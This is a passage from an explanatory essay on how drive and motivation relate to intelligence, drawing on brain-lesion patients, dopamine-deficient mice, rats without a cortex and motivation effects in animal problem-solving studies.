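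These criticisms affect Damasio's explanation more than his observation that patients can pass intelligence tests and still make ruinous decisions. It is less certain that their problem-solving is otherwise intact. According to Schneider and Koenigs, groups of patients with damage like EVR's have made poor savings plans, and have broken rules while running errands in a shopping centre. Patients asked to search for a flat took longer than healthy people and found fewer workable options. In a 2017 study of everyday predicaments, such as being unable to pay a restaurant bill, patients also thought of fewer valid solutions, unlike EVR in 1991. Solving open-ended problems may therefore depend on a sense of value even before people choose a solution, because they need to judge which half-formed ideas are worth developing.

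Some patients also have inconsistent preferences. They may prefer A to B and B to C, but then choose C over A. They cannot settle on a best flat unless somebody else supplies the standard. So if a problem includes deciding what counts as a good result, EVR's case supports the view that intelligence depends on drives, but it gives that view much less support if someone else has already decided.

### When thinking is worth the effort

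Even with a clear goal, people have to decide how hard to think. In 2013, the neuroscientists Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the brain treats mental effort as an investment. It estimates the expected value of control, or EVC, for each amount of effort e:

EVC(e) = Σ P(outcome | e) × V(outcome) − C(e)

P is the probability of an outcome if the person makes a given amount of effort, V is how much the outcome is worth to them, and C is the cost of the effort. The sum covers all possible outcomes, and the person makes the amount of effort with the highest total.

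Suppose someone answering a test question cares only about getting it right. A right answer is worth 10 to them in one case and 2 in the other.

| Effort | Chance of a right answer | Cost | EVC if the answer is worth 10 | EVC if the answer is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Think | 80% | 1 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Think very hard | 90% | 4 | 5 | −2.2 |

The person thinks about the question if a right answer is worth 10 and guesses if it is worth 2. Their ability (second column) is the same in both cases, but an examiner would see them get 80% of such questions right in the first case and 50% in the second. Finding it harder to make an effort could have the same effect. If the effort of thinking counted as 4 instead of 1, the person would guess even when a right answer was worth 10.

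Andrew Westbrook and colleagues found evidence in 2020 that dopamine influences this calculation. They offered healthy young adults different sums of money for easier and harder memory tasks, and used brain scans to estimate how readily each person's caudate made dopamine. People with a greater capacity to make it were more willing to take on hard tasks. Two drugs that affect dopamine, methylphenidate and sulpiride, increased willingness in those with a lower capacity. The participants seemed to give more weight to the money and less to the effort. The experiment measured willingness to do mental work, so it does not show that dopamine made people better at it.

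If mental effort works this way, drive could affect almost any hard problem, including one set by somebody else. This would also explain why patients can answer questions but seldom set themselves any. A doctor's question might make an answer seem more worthwhile or easier to begin, and a patient sitting alone lacks that help. But the formula explains deliberate thought better than it explains the patients' empty minds. Healthy people daydream, worry and remember tunes without trying to, so finding mental effort very hard should not stop all of a patient's thoughts.

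Research on dreams suggests that these patients can still produce thoughts without a prompt. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that Isabelle Arnulf and her colleagues in Paris woke patients with auto-activation deficit from REM sleep. Some patients whose minds were blank during the day said they had been dreaming. The researchers think signals from deeper in the brain set off the dreams, so the patients did not have to start them deliberately. However, dreaming is very different from working through a problem.

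### Paying people to do better on IQ tests

If test scores depended heavily on motivation, offering healthy people money should raise their scores a lot. In 2011, Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined the results of experiments that had done this and estimated an average gain of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points, with larger gains among people with below-average scores. A gain of that size would make KD's normal IQ surprising, because money had so little effect on his behaviour.

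The estimate is probably too high. The psychologist Stephen Breuning, who pleaded guilty in 1988 to submitting false research data, reported some of the largest gains. The case concerned his drug research, but it leaves little reason to trust his results on incentives. In 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported three experiments with a total of 1,201 adults. The combined gain was about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points, and the effect was not statistically significant in any single experiment.

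People who tried harder tended to score higher in Bates and Gignac's other studies, but this does not show that effort caused the difference. People may try harder because they find the questions manageable. The experiments with money are better evidence, and they suggest that extra motivation adds little to the scores of people who are already cooperating.

That makes KD's result easier to understand. He may have needed only enough motivation to sit down and answer, and an attentive examiner could have helped him find it. Motivation beyond that may not improve performance, but someone with none would not answer at all. The experiments did not test that case, since volunteers who receive no bonus usually still want to do reasonably well.

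### How much the patients can show

Few people have normal intelligence but very little drive, and damage to the basal ganglia does not usually produce this combination. Bhatia and Marsden's review, *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, found a marked loss of initiative in 28% of patients with damage to the caudate and 10% of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei (the putamen and globus pallidus). Doctors are also more likely to write about a patient whose intelligence is strikingly normal than about one who has lost both intelligence and drive. The published cases therefore show that the combination is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

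Many of these patients have wider damage than their scans first suggest. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain and had lost their drive but kept their intellect. Two had lost tissue throughout the brain, and scans of seven showed low activity in the front of the frontal lobes. The low activity could be a direct result of the loss of drive, or a sign that the frontal lobes were no longer working properly. *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, a study of 182 people with brain damage by Barbey, Colom and colleagues, linked low general intelligence to damage in a network that included frontal and parietal areas of the left cortex. So it makes sense that someone with a small injury deep in the brain could keep a normal IQ if this network still worked.

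Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, observed what patients do when nobody gives them a particular task. They furnished a waiting room with games, magazines, food and drinks, told people to make themselves at ease, and filmed them for seven minutes. Healthy people explored the room and then settled into an activity. Fourteen people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often causes apathy, were mostly inactive and explored less efficiently. Their general thinking was also impaired, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of reduced drive from those of reduced ability. The same test would be more informative with patients like KD, who do well when an examiner tells them what to do.

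EVR, KD, the professor and the bridge player had all grown up with normal drives. Two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in infancy, one of whom had a tumour removed at three months, made bad decisions much as EVR did. But they also did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning that patients injured as adults can usually pass. They may never have learned to reason well about these matters because they lacked the normal emotional response to reward, punishment and other people. Damage to the developing brain could also have impaired their reasoning directly, so these two cases cannot settle how far learning depends on drive.

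## Animals with dopamine or cortex removed

Unlike studies of adults with brain damage, animal experiments can test how much learning itself depends on drive. Researchers can remove an animal's drive before training it on a task and restore the drive afterwards. If the animal then performs well at once, it must have learned the task while the drive was missing.

### Rats that learned a maze for nothing

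The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known forerunner of such experiments in 1930, in which they withheld the reward from some of the rats but left the drive intact. Once a day they put hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group first found food on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth it made about as few errors as the group fed every day.

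The third group could not have learned so many turns from a single meal. The rats must have learned much of the layout during the ten days without food, although their behaviour gave little sign of it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

The result was a problem for Hull's theory, in which habit strength grows only when a response is followed by a drop in some need. His later equation could explain why food changed the rats' behaviour overnight, since food raises the incentive term K, but it could not easily explain how the rats had formed their habits. One suggestion was that leaving the maze was a small reward, because the experimenters then took the rats back to their cages. That would also account for the slight improvement in the group that never found food.

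Another reply is that exploration is itself a drive. In 1954, the psychologist K. C. Montgomery gave rats a choice between two arms of a simple maze, neither of which led to food. The rats learned to choose the arm that led to a larger maze they could explore. If rats want to explore, Tolman and Honzik withheld food but left another reward in place. Their rats were also hungry throughout, and may have been searching for food every day. Latent learning therefore shows that rats can learn without a food reward, but not that they can learn without drives.

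A drive may limit what an animal learns. In 1946, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran thirsty rats in a Y-shaped maze with water on one side and food on the other. When the rats were later made hungry instead of thirsty, they kept going to the side that had held water. They had found the food many times while thirsty, but either had not learned where it was or could not use that knowledge. Similar experiments in other laboratories had mixed results, so thirst evidently does not always have this effect.

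### Rats that like sugar and starve

Most researchers who have tried to remove a drive from an animal have done so by removing dopamine. Dopamine goes mainly to the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that includes the caudate, the putamen and, below them, the nucleus accumbens. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson used a nerve poison to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum of rats. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve even when food is in front of them unless someone feeds them.

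Berridge and Robinson squirted solutions into the rats' mouths and filmed their faces. The rats licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitter quinine, just as healthy rats do. The researchers then taught them to associate a sweet taste with illness, and the rats began to gape at that taste, so they had learned a new dislike despite having almost no dopamine. When the researchers gave them diazepam, a sedative that makes food taste better to rats, their pleasure reactions increased, as they do in healthy rats.

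Berridge and Robinson used this evidence to divide reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning, and argued that only "wanting" needs dopamine. Their experiment supports separating "wanting" from "liking" better than it supports separating "wanting" from learning. A rat can learn to dislike a taste without having to find anything out or do anything to get what it wants, so rats without dopamine might still learn this but be unable to learn how to reach a goal.

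### What a sated rat and a hungry rat know

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put the difference between learning and "wanting" into a formula. For a cue that comes just before a reward, it amounts to

W = κ × V

W is how much the cue makes the animal "want" the reward, and V is the value the animal has learned to expect after the cue. The multiplier κ (kappa) depends on the state of the body and the dopamine system. It is 1 if the animal is in the same state as when it learned, higher if it has become hungrier, and lower if it has just eaten.

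In the simulation that Zhang and colleagues ran, V rises with each pairing t of cue and food according to

V(t) = 1.3 × (1 − e^(−t/3))

After ten pairings, V is about 1.25. Suppose three rats have all learned this much, and κ is 0.2 for one that has just eaten a large meal and 2 for one that has missed several meals.

| Rat | Learned value V | State κ | "Wanting" W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
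| As hungry as in training | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Hungrier than in training | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |

The hungriest rat "wants" the food ten times as much as the sated one, but all three have learned the same thing about the cue. If losing dopamine pushes κ towards zero, a rat could keep all its knowledge but have almost no urge to use it.

Multiplying by κ cannot explain the rats that jumped on a lever associated with disgustingly salty water once their bodies were short of sodium. The learned value of that lever was negative, and κ is always positive, so the product would stay negative. For such reversals, Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ instead:

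W = V + log κ

If V is −1.25 and κ rises to 5, W becomes about 0.36, so something repulsive becomes mildly attractive. In a version of the experiment with tones, the researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, which passes on signals from the nucleus accumbens. Before the rats lost sodium, cells there fired strongly at a tone that signalled sugar but not at one that signalled brine. Afterwards, they fired at least as strongly at the brine tone as at the sugar tone, although the rats had not tasted brine again. The response to the sugar tone did not increase.

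That last result answers an old objection to Hull, whose single general drive could not explain why an animal seeks one thing rather than another. In this theory, each need has its own κ, so a shortage of salt makes cues for salt attractive without affecting other cues. But the theory can either multiply or add, depending on the case, which makes it easier to fit to results than to refute. The formula also takes V as given. It implies that an animal can know something without acting on it, but doesn't show that the animal could have learned it while κ was near zero. Motivational state might affect learning too, so *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* simulates learning at high and low motivation.

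### Mice that cannot make dopamine

The best test of learning without "wanting" comes from mice that cannot make dopamine. Zhou and Palmiter (1995) created them by disabling the gene for an enzyme that cells need to make dopamine, as described in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*. They then restored the enzyme in cells that make noradrenaline, a related chemical, so that the mice would lack only dopamine. The mice seemed healthy at birth, but within a few weeks they had almost stopped moving and eating. Within minutes of an injection of L-dopa, the drug that made KD respond to money, they moved and ate more than ordinary mice.

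The brain circuits for movement and feeding looked nearly normal in the mice without dopamine, so dopamine is not needed to build them. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that 10% of the usual dopamine level in the striatum is enough to make the mice eat.

Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter explain in *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice* (2005) how researchers can choose when these mice have dopamine. A daily injection of L-dopa keeps a mouse alive and supplies dopamine for about eight hours. By the next day, its brain contains less than 1% of the normal amount, and researchers can test it. In this state the mouse still likes sucrose and saccharin, but it would starve even with food within reach.

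Mice without dopamine barely move, so they cannot run a maze, however much they have learned. The researchers therefore gave the mice caffeine, which makes them walk and eat without restoring their dopamine. They could then let a mouse learn on caffeine and later give it L-dopa to test what it had learned.

### Choosing at random, then choosing correctly

In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Siobhan Robinson and colleagues (2005) tested dopamine-deficient mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Mice given L-dopa learned to go to the food about as well as ordinary mice. Mice given caffeine, which still had no dopamine, chose between the arms at random. When they chose the right arm, they ate all the food but took about three times as long to approach it.

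These mice appeared to have learned nothing. When the researchers then gave them L-dopa, they preferred the arm with the food on the first day. If they had learned nothing on caffeine, they should still have chosen at random that day, so they must already have known where the food was. As in Tolman and Honzik's maze, the animals showed what they knew only when they had a reason to use it, though here the researchers changed the mice rather than the food.

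Hnasko and colleagues found much the same with morphine. On each of three days, they shut mice without dopamine in one compartment after injecting them with salt water, and in another after injecting them with morphine. They later let the mice move freely between the two. Mice on caffeine during this test spent more time in the morphine compartment if they had received a medium or high dose of morphine, but showed no preference after a low dose. Other mice also received the low dose while without dopamine, but had L-dopa during the test, and they preferred the morphine compartment. The mice had evidently learned something from the low dose that they did not act on without dopamine.

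Both experiments show that an animal can learn where a reward is when it has too little dopamine to go after it, but not that it can learn with no motivation at all. The mice on caffeine ate the food when they reached it and presumably enjoyed it. Each experiment also required the mice to learn only one fact. Because L-dopa had given them some dopamine every day, they had spent much of their lives eating, exploring and learning as other mice do. A mouse that had never had dopamine might not have learned so easily.

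### The lever that paid

The same laboratory then used a task in which mice had to learn what to do, described in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006). The researchers first gave dopamine-deficient mice L-dopa for a week and taught them to press either of two levers for a food pellet. After that, only one lever delivered food, and lights blinked above it. Pressing the other lever turned off the lights and disabled both levers for 20 seconds.

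Five mice received L-dopa before each daily session, and five received caffeine. Over 12 days, the mice on L-dopa pressed the lever that delivered food pellets increasingly often. The mice on caffeine never showed a clear preference for it. They were able to press, but they often roamed around the box before finding the pellet they had earned, and this delay grew over the 12 days. The mice on L-dopa collected their pellets within five seconds on average.

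All ten mice then had L-dopa for another 12 days. If the caffeine group had already learned which lever gave a reward, it should have chosen that lever on the first day, as the mice in the T-maze had chosen the right arm. Instead, it improved gradually. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to learn this task. But the caffeine group improved faster than the L-dopa group had in the first 12 days, so it may have learned something useful without dopamine. With only five mice in each group, it is hard to tell how much.

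### Why the mice learned one task and not the other

Robinson and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for the failure in the lever box is the delay before the mouse ate. The mouse had to connect a pellet with something it had done earlier, and if it had wandered around in between, it might no longer have linked the two. In the T-maze, the food was in the place the mouse had to remember, so even a slow mouse was still there when it ate.

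Their preferred explanation is that the mice lacked motivation. A mouse that doesn't much want a pellet has little reason to notice which lever produces one, or to fetch it. The mice on caffeine also pressed about half as often as those on L-dopa, so they had fewer chances to learn which lever worked. On this explanation, drive affects learning partly by making an animal act, because an animal that never tries anything cannot discover what works, even if its brain could have learned from the result.

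The design could also have made the lever task harder, because the mice had spent a week learning that both levers gave a reward and then had to learn that only one did. Caffeine may interfere with learning, although it did not stop the mice from learning the T-maze.

In a further experiment, Robinson and colleagues used a virus to restore dopamine mainly in the dorsal striatum, the upper part that includes the caudate and putamen. The 13 treated mice learned which lever delivered food just as well as 11 ordinary mice did. Some of them then had to press 300 times for six pellets, and worked as hard as ordinary mice. Because learning and effort recovered together, the experiment cannot show whether the mice had failed to learn because they did not want the food enough or because dopamine is part of learning itself.

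In *Dopamine dependency for acquisition and performance of Pavlovian conditioned response* (2014), Darvas, Wunsch and colleagues paired a signal with food for mice that had about 5% of the normal dopamine in the striatum. Ordinary mice learn to approach when such a signal appears, but these mice were very bad at learning to do so without L-dopa. Once they had learned, the response faded only gradually after the researchers stopped the L-dopa. Extra dopamine seemed to matter more for learning this response than for continuing it, whereas mice in the T-maze had learned without dopamine but needed it to use what they knew.

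Whether an animal needs dopamine to acquire an ability or to exercise it has no single answer, and varies even between parts of the striatum. According to Darvas and colleagues, mice with dopamine only in the lower part of the striatum could learn to approach a signal. Mice with dopamine only in the upper part could not, and responded to the signal only after they had practised touching it to earn food.

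### A teaching signal or a source of "wanting"

Two theories of dopamine make different predictions about these mice. In the older theory, dopamine is a teaching signal. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found that most of a monkey's dopamine cells fired in a burst when it received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead. The prediction error δ in temporal difference learning behaves the same way, since a fully expected reward produces no error. If the brain can learn about rewards only from this signal, mice without dopamine should not learn where food is.

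The T-maze result contradicts that prediction. A defender of the theory can reply that the brain has several ways to learn, and that remembering a place relies on one that needs little dopamine. This reply fits the lever result, but it narrows the theory from all learning about reward to only some kinds.

The incentive salience theory has the opposite strengths. It easily explains the T-maze result, because the mice had learned the value V but could not turn it into "wanting". It can also explain the lever task, if the mice failed to learn because nothing about the lever attracted them. The fading response in Darvas's mice is harder for it to explain. If "wanting" depends on dopamine at the moment the signal appears, the mice should have lost interest as soon as the L-dopa stopped. The 5% of dopamine they had left may have been enough to sustain a familiar response, or the response may have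 become a habit.

*Putting desire on a budget* discusses a third account, from the neuroscientist John Salamone, in which dopamine affects how hard an animal will work. Altering rats' dopamine does not change which foods they prefer when the food is free, but rats with more dopamine will work harder for a favourite. This could explain why the mice on caffeine pressed so little and collected their pellets so slowly. It does not obviously explain why they chose arms at random in the T-maze, where walking to the food took no more effort than walking to the empty arm.

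Researchers have also tried increasing dopamine. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (Pecina, Cagniard and colleagues, 2003) reports tests on mice with a mutation that raises the dopamine between their nerve cells by 70%. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, these mice set off sooner, paused less and learned in fewer trials than ordinary mice. They did not lick their lips more at sugar, so they seemed to want it more without enjoying it more. The extra dopamine may have improved their learning directly, or it may have made them more eager, so that they wasted less time and learned sooner. Later tests support the second explanation. Mice with the same mutation learned to press a lever for food no faster or slower than ordinary mice, but would press more times for each pellet.

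Neuroscientists have not settled how dopamine affects learning and behaviour. Joshua Berke argued in 2018 that it affects both learning and current behaviour. In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) argue that a newer experiment confirms that dopamine drives learning through prediction errors and not just by changing how valuable a reward seems. But The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a field still divided over whether to modify the prediction-error theory or abandon it.

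If dopamine does both jobs, a mouse that fails to learn without it may have lost either its drive or a signal its brain uses to determine what to learn. The T-maze result is therefore more informative than the lever result, because learning without dopamine shows that neither job was essential in that task.

Blocking dopamine receptors in one brain region does not remove every drive. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers blocked these receptors in the nucleus accumbens of animals that were short of salt. The animals still sought salt as much as before, although the same drug changed how much water they drank.

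### Finding out what food is worth

Under the formula for incentive salience, a new bodily need can make a cue attractive immediately. Planned actions change more slowly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied this slower change in rats in the 1990s and called it incentive learning.

In one of Balleine's experiments, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. He then made them hungry and let them press the lever, but it no longer delivered anything, so they could not learn about the food during the test. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. The others pressed no more than rats that had been fed, even though they knew that the lever produced the food.

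Conversely, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when full, unless they had already tried the food on a full stomach. They seemed to act on a stored value for the food, which changed only after they had eaten it in their new state.

Dickinson and Balleine concluded that an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth to it in a particular state before that state can influence its plans. Cognitive wanting therefore depends on past experience in a way that incentive salience does not. Rats deciding whether to press a lever for food relied on their memory of the food, whereas the salt lever attracted rats directly, so they attacked it without having to taste brine again.

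These results support part of the claim that ability depends on drive. A rat must have eaten while hungry before it can plan well for hunger, and knowledge about levers can't substitute for that experience. After that meal, however, the value it learned can guide its actions even when it is no longer hungry, so drive seems to matter more for learning the value than for using it.

A rat can learn what food is worth when it is hungry only through its own experience. A person can learn from a friend that hot soup is good after a long, cold walk, and pack some for their first one. If the value of food is information that a planner can use, it may not matter whether it came from the planner's own hunger or someone else's.

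Dopamine also seems to matter less for learning what a food is worth. In 2000, Dickinson and his colleagues reported that blocking rats' dopamine receptors with drugs reduced the influence of reward cues on their lever pressing, but did not stop them from learning a food's value in a new state. This gives Berridge's distinction between the two kinds of wanting some pharmacological support as well as behavioural support. A mouse without dopamine may therefore still have some of the brain mechanisms for planning.

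### Rats without a cortex

Rats without a cortex are fairly close to an animal with strong drives and little ability, the reverse of a mouse that knows where food is but does not seek it. Surgeons remove the tissue that Hawkins considers the source of intelligence and leave most of the older structures that he considers the source of desire.

The neuroscientist Björn Merker noted in a 2007 review that someone casually watching rats without a cortex in a cage might not notice anything wrong. The rats need no prompting to eat, drink, groom, climb, fight, sleep or play. Both sexes also mate, at least with a healthy partner, and females can raise young, although they are less competent mothers. When Jaak Panksepp and his colleagues removed the cortex from newborn rats, they still chased and wrestled with other young rats in play, though not in an entirely normal way.

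Rats without a cortex are much worse at some kinds of problem. In 1984, Ian Whishaw and Bryan Kolb put rats in a tank of cloudy water, where they had to find a platform to stand on. Those without a cortex learned to swim to a platform they could see. When it was under the surface, they could not learn its location from landmarks around the room, as healthy rats quickly do. They presumably wanted to get out of the water in both cases, so a lack of drive does not explain the difference.

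Animals without a cortex can still learn some things. The rats in the tank had learned to approach a visible platform, and David Oakley trained rabbits without a neocortex to press a lever for food. The older parts of the brain can evidently learn which objects to approach and which simple actions bring a reward, so Hawkins's division of the brain into one part that learns and another that motivates is too simple.

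### Do the two cases make a double dissociation?

Mice without dopamine can learn where food is but do not go to it. Rats without a cortex go after food, mates and playmates but cannot learn where a hidden platform is. These findings look like a double dissociation between seeking a reward and learning where to find it, which would rule out the idea that both depend on a single resource.

The comparison is inexact because the animals are of different species, and finding the right arm of a T-maze is much easier than working out a position from distant landmarks. The mice could have learned the T-maze by remembering what the arm looked like, which is more like swimming to a visible platform. Robinson and colleagues mention that dopamine-deficient mice have also learned to escape from a water maze. This makes the two sets of experiments more comparable, but not every water maze requires an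 animal to use distant landmarks.

A different pattern appears when we include the lever tasks.

| | Seeks food unprompted | Learns where a reward is | Learns which lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice without dopamine | No | Yes, in a T-maze | Poorly, if at all |
| Animals without a cortex | Yes | Not from distant landmarks | Yes, in simple tasks |

The last two columns also form a double dissociation, but between two kinds of learning, one that depends more on the cortex and one that depends more on dopamine. This makes it harder to say that removing dopamine takes away only drive or that removing the cortex takes away only ability, since each operation takes away some of both.

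The experiments separate a particular drive from a particular kind of knowledge, but they provide much weaker evidence about problem-solving ability, which involves reaching outcomes in unfamiliar ways. A mouse that remembers which arm holds food has learned a fact but has not had to work anything out. A better test would let mice without dopamine explore a maze with several routes to food. The researchers could then block the usual route, give the mice L-dopa and see whether they took a detour on the first attempt. Mice that did would have learned enough without dopamine to solve a new problem once it was restored. Testing whether mice could also work out the detour without dopamine would require a way for them to show their answer without having to want the food.

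## What animal problem-solving tests measure

Healthy animals also have to want food before they will solve a problem to get it, and some want it more than others. Biologists often give a group of animals a puzzle with food inside and treat those that open it as more intelligent. Usually only a minority succeed. *A problem with problem solving* (van Horik and Madden, 2016) cites earlier studies in which 15% of 62 hyenas, 10% of 135 meerkats and 14% of 236 great tits and blue tits succeeded. The other animals may have been unable to reach the food, or may not have tried very hard.

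### Hunger and curiosity

In 1945, the psychologist Herbert Birch varied how much six young chimpanzees wanted to solve problems by withholding food for between 2 and 48 hours beforehand. They could solve the problems with strings or sticks. When they had eaten recently, they were easily distracted. When they were very hungry, they concentrated on the food, repeated actions that had already failed, and sometimes screamed or had tantrums. They did best when moderately hungry, because they kept working but could still notice other things that mattered, such as a stick lying nearby.

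Two days without food presumably did not change the chimpanzees' ability, so hunger must have affected how well they used it. One possible reason is that, in Hull's equation, drive multiplies the strength of every habit, which widens the gap between the strongest habit and the rest. If reaching straight for food has a strength of 0.8 and looking around for a stick has a strength of 0.5, the gap is 0.3 when drive is 1 but 0.9 when drive is 3. A very hungry animal would then find it harder to stop reaching and try something else.

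Drives other than hunger are also involved. *The interplay of prior experience and motivation* (Ebel and Call, 2018) describes another experiment that Birch published in the same year. Most of his chimpanzees failed at first to rake in food with a hoe, but succeeded after playing freely with sticks. Play had apparently taught them something they could later use to get food.

Harlow's rhesus monkeys also got better at puzzles without rewards. In 1950, he and his colleagues left a puzzle made of several fastenings in the cages of four monkeys for 12 days, and the monkeys became quick and accurate at taking it apart. In another of his experiments, two monkeys kept working at a similar puzzle for about ten hours.

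Ebel and Call would describe this as exploration, since they reserve "problem-solving" for handling objects to get something else, such as food or escape. But the monkeys had learned to open an unfamiliar device, which is an ability whatever we call it. Menzel (1991), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, reported that chimpanzees would sometimes attempt a discrimination problem for food instead of taking freely available food. Making animals equally hungry therefore does not ensure that they are equally motivated, because the puzzle itself may interest some more than others.

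### A worm under a clear lid

Van Horik and Madden raised 200 pheasant chicks from one day old so that the birds would have similar diets and experience. After up to two hours without its usual food, each bird chose when to walk into a test chamber. One mealworm lay in the open near a device, to test whether the bird was willing to approach, and another was visible inside the device. The bird had up to two minutes to reach the worm inside.

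The birds had to peck the lid off an upturned shot glass in the first task and tip over a hinged glass in the second. Of those that took the free worm, 50% solved the first task at the first attempt and 43% solved the second. Only 2 of 20 birds (10%) tipped over an empty hinged glass, so most birds that opened the baited glasses were probably after the worm.

Birds that took the free worm sooner or pecked more were more likely to succeed. Birds that solved the hinged glass on both days needed only about three pecks each time. On average, the unsuccessful birds hardly tried, making even fewer pecks.

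Successful pheasants did not become significantly faster at any task on the second day. In the third task, birds could remove a clear lid from a dish by using a matchstick as a lever or pulling a wire loop. Of the 20 birds that opened the dish twice, 9 used a different method the second time. Van Horik and Madden concluded that differences in motivation alone could explain why some pheasants succeeded and others failed.

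The evidence for motivation is good, but the evidence against differences in ability is weaker. Each bird was given each task only twice, which left little chance to learn. The average time to open the dish fell from 37 to 24 seconds, and a few more attempts might have shown this improvement was real. Success with the lidded glass predicted success with the hinged glass but not with the dish, which required grasping instead of pecking. If only eagerness for worms mattered, it should have helped with all three. However, the birds were given the dish seven weeks later, and their eagerness could have changed by then.

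Among birds that took the free worm, 12 of 17 (71%) opened an empty dish, compared with 38 of 83 (46%) that opened one with a worm inside. Most birds that could see a worm pecked at the clear lid above it, which did not help. Of the 12 birds that opened the empty dish, one pecked the lid and the rest went only for the matchstick or the loop, possibly out of curiosity.

Van Horik and Madden report the difference in success as statistically significant, but a standard test on those four numbers alone would not rule out chance. Still, the way the birds pecked suggests that wanting the worm drew their attention to the wrong place, much as extreme hunger did in Birch's chimpanzees. Success is a poor measure of motivation here, because it would imply that pheasants care more about an empty dish than about a worm.

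### Cockatoos that did not join in

Differences in willingness can also mislead researchers who compare groups. Many biologists have thought captivity makes animals better at technical problems, since captive animals have spare time and get used to human objects. Rössler, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2020), in *Using an Innovation Arena to compare wild-caught and laboratory Goffin’s cockatoos*, tested this on 11 laboratory-raised parrots and 8 caught in Indonesia. They arranged 20 clear boxes in a semicircle, each with a treat inside and a different way to get it out, such as pulling a drawer or pressing a button. Each bird had 20-minute sessions until it stopped finding new solutions.

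Some birds hardly went near the boxes. The researchers classed a bird as motivated if it never needed coaxing with food to start touching them. By this standard, 10 of the 11 laboratory birds were motivated but only 3 of the 8 wild-caught ones. The three motivated wild birds had no previous experience of such tasks, but they found about as many solutions as the motivated laboratory birds, and at a similar rate. Comparing the two groups without accounting for motivation would have made the laboratory birds look much better at solving problems.

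Rössler and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare all the birds while holding motivation constant. With their estimates filled in, it was roughly

log [p / (1 − p)] = a − 0.09 G + 2.71 M₁ + 0.91 M₂ + 1.72 S

Here p is the probability that a bird solves a given box, a is a constant, and G is 1 for a laboratory bird and 0 for a wild one. M₁ reflects how much the bird touched the boxes and stayed near them, M₂ is a second measure of its interest, and S is the session number. A one-standard-deviation increase in M₁ multiplies the odds of success by about 15. Being a laboratory bird multiplies them by about 0.9, which is almost no difference, but with so few birds the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.

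A more basic problem with the model is that M₂ is partly a measure of success. It rose when a bird handled boxes it had already solved, which requires solving one first, and fell when a bird touched boxes without solving them. Holding M₂ constant may therefore have hidden some of the difference in ability that the researchers were looking for. The direct comparison of motivated birds avoids this problem, but only three of those birds were wild.

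The laboratory birds may have been keener because they had often got food from devices before. If so, experience had changed what they expected to gain from trying, rather than their general problem-solving ability. They had also used sticks to push food out of devices, which may have taught them a skill that helped with the button, the fourth-easiest task for them but the eleventh-easiest for wild birds. Most of the unmotivated birds solved at least one box during the study, so their lack of interest did not mean a complete lack of ability.

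### Persistence and accuracy in finches and great tits

In *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin's finches*, Ibáñez de Aldecoa, Tebbich and Griffin (2023) measured persistence and motivation separately, although biologists often use persistence as a sign of motivation. They gave 39 wild finches of four species a clear box that opened in four ways. They measured persistence by counting how often a bird touched the opening mechanisms in each trial it took part in. If a bird ignored the box for a whole trial, they left the box open so the bird could feed from it and regain interest. Birds that needed this more often, relative to the number of trials they took part in, counted as less motivated.

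More persistent birds opened the box in fewer trials, but a bird's motivation score did not predict how soon it succeeded. The most persistent species were woodpecker finches and cactus finches, which dig for insects hidden in wood or cactus pads. According to the researchers' model, a typical cactus finch first opened the box after about 3 trials, while a small ground finch, which mostly eats seeds and fruit, took about 17.

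Ibáñez de Aldecoa and colleagues suggest that persistence evolved because it helped some species reach hidden food, and that it happens to help with new problems too. A woodpecker finch may therefore keep working at a box because its species normally feeds that way, even if it wants the food no more than a ground finch does. Persistence would then be partly a habit or a skill. However, the motivation score was crude, because a bird that touched the box just once in every trial would have counted as fully motivated.

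In *How to solve novel problems*, Cauchard, Bize and Doligez (2024) gave wild great tits a reason other than food to solve a problem. On the Swedish island of Gotland, they fixed a door over the entrance to nest-boxes containing young chicks. To get in and feed the chicks, a parent had to pull a string with its leg while sliding under the door. The parents had an hour to try on each of two days, and succeeded in 384 of 884 tests (43%).

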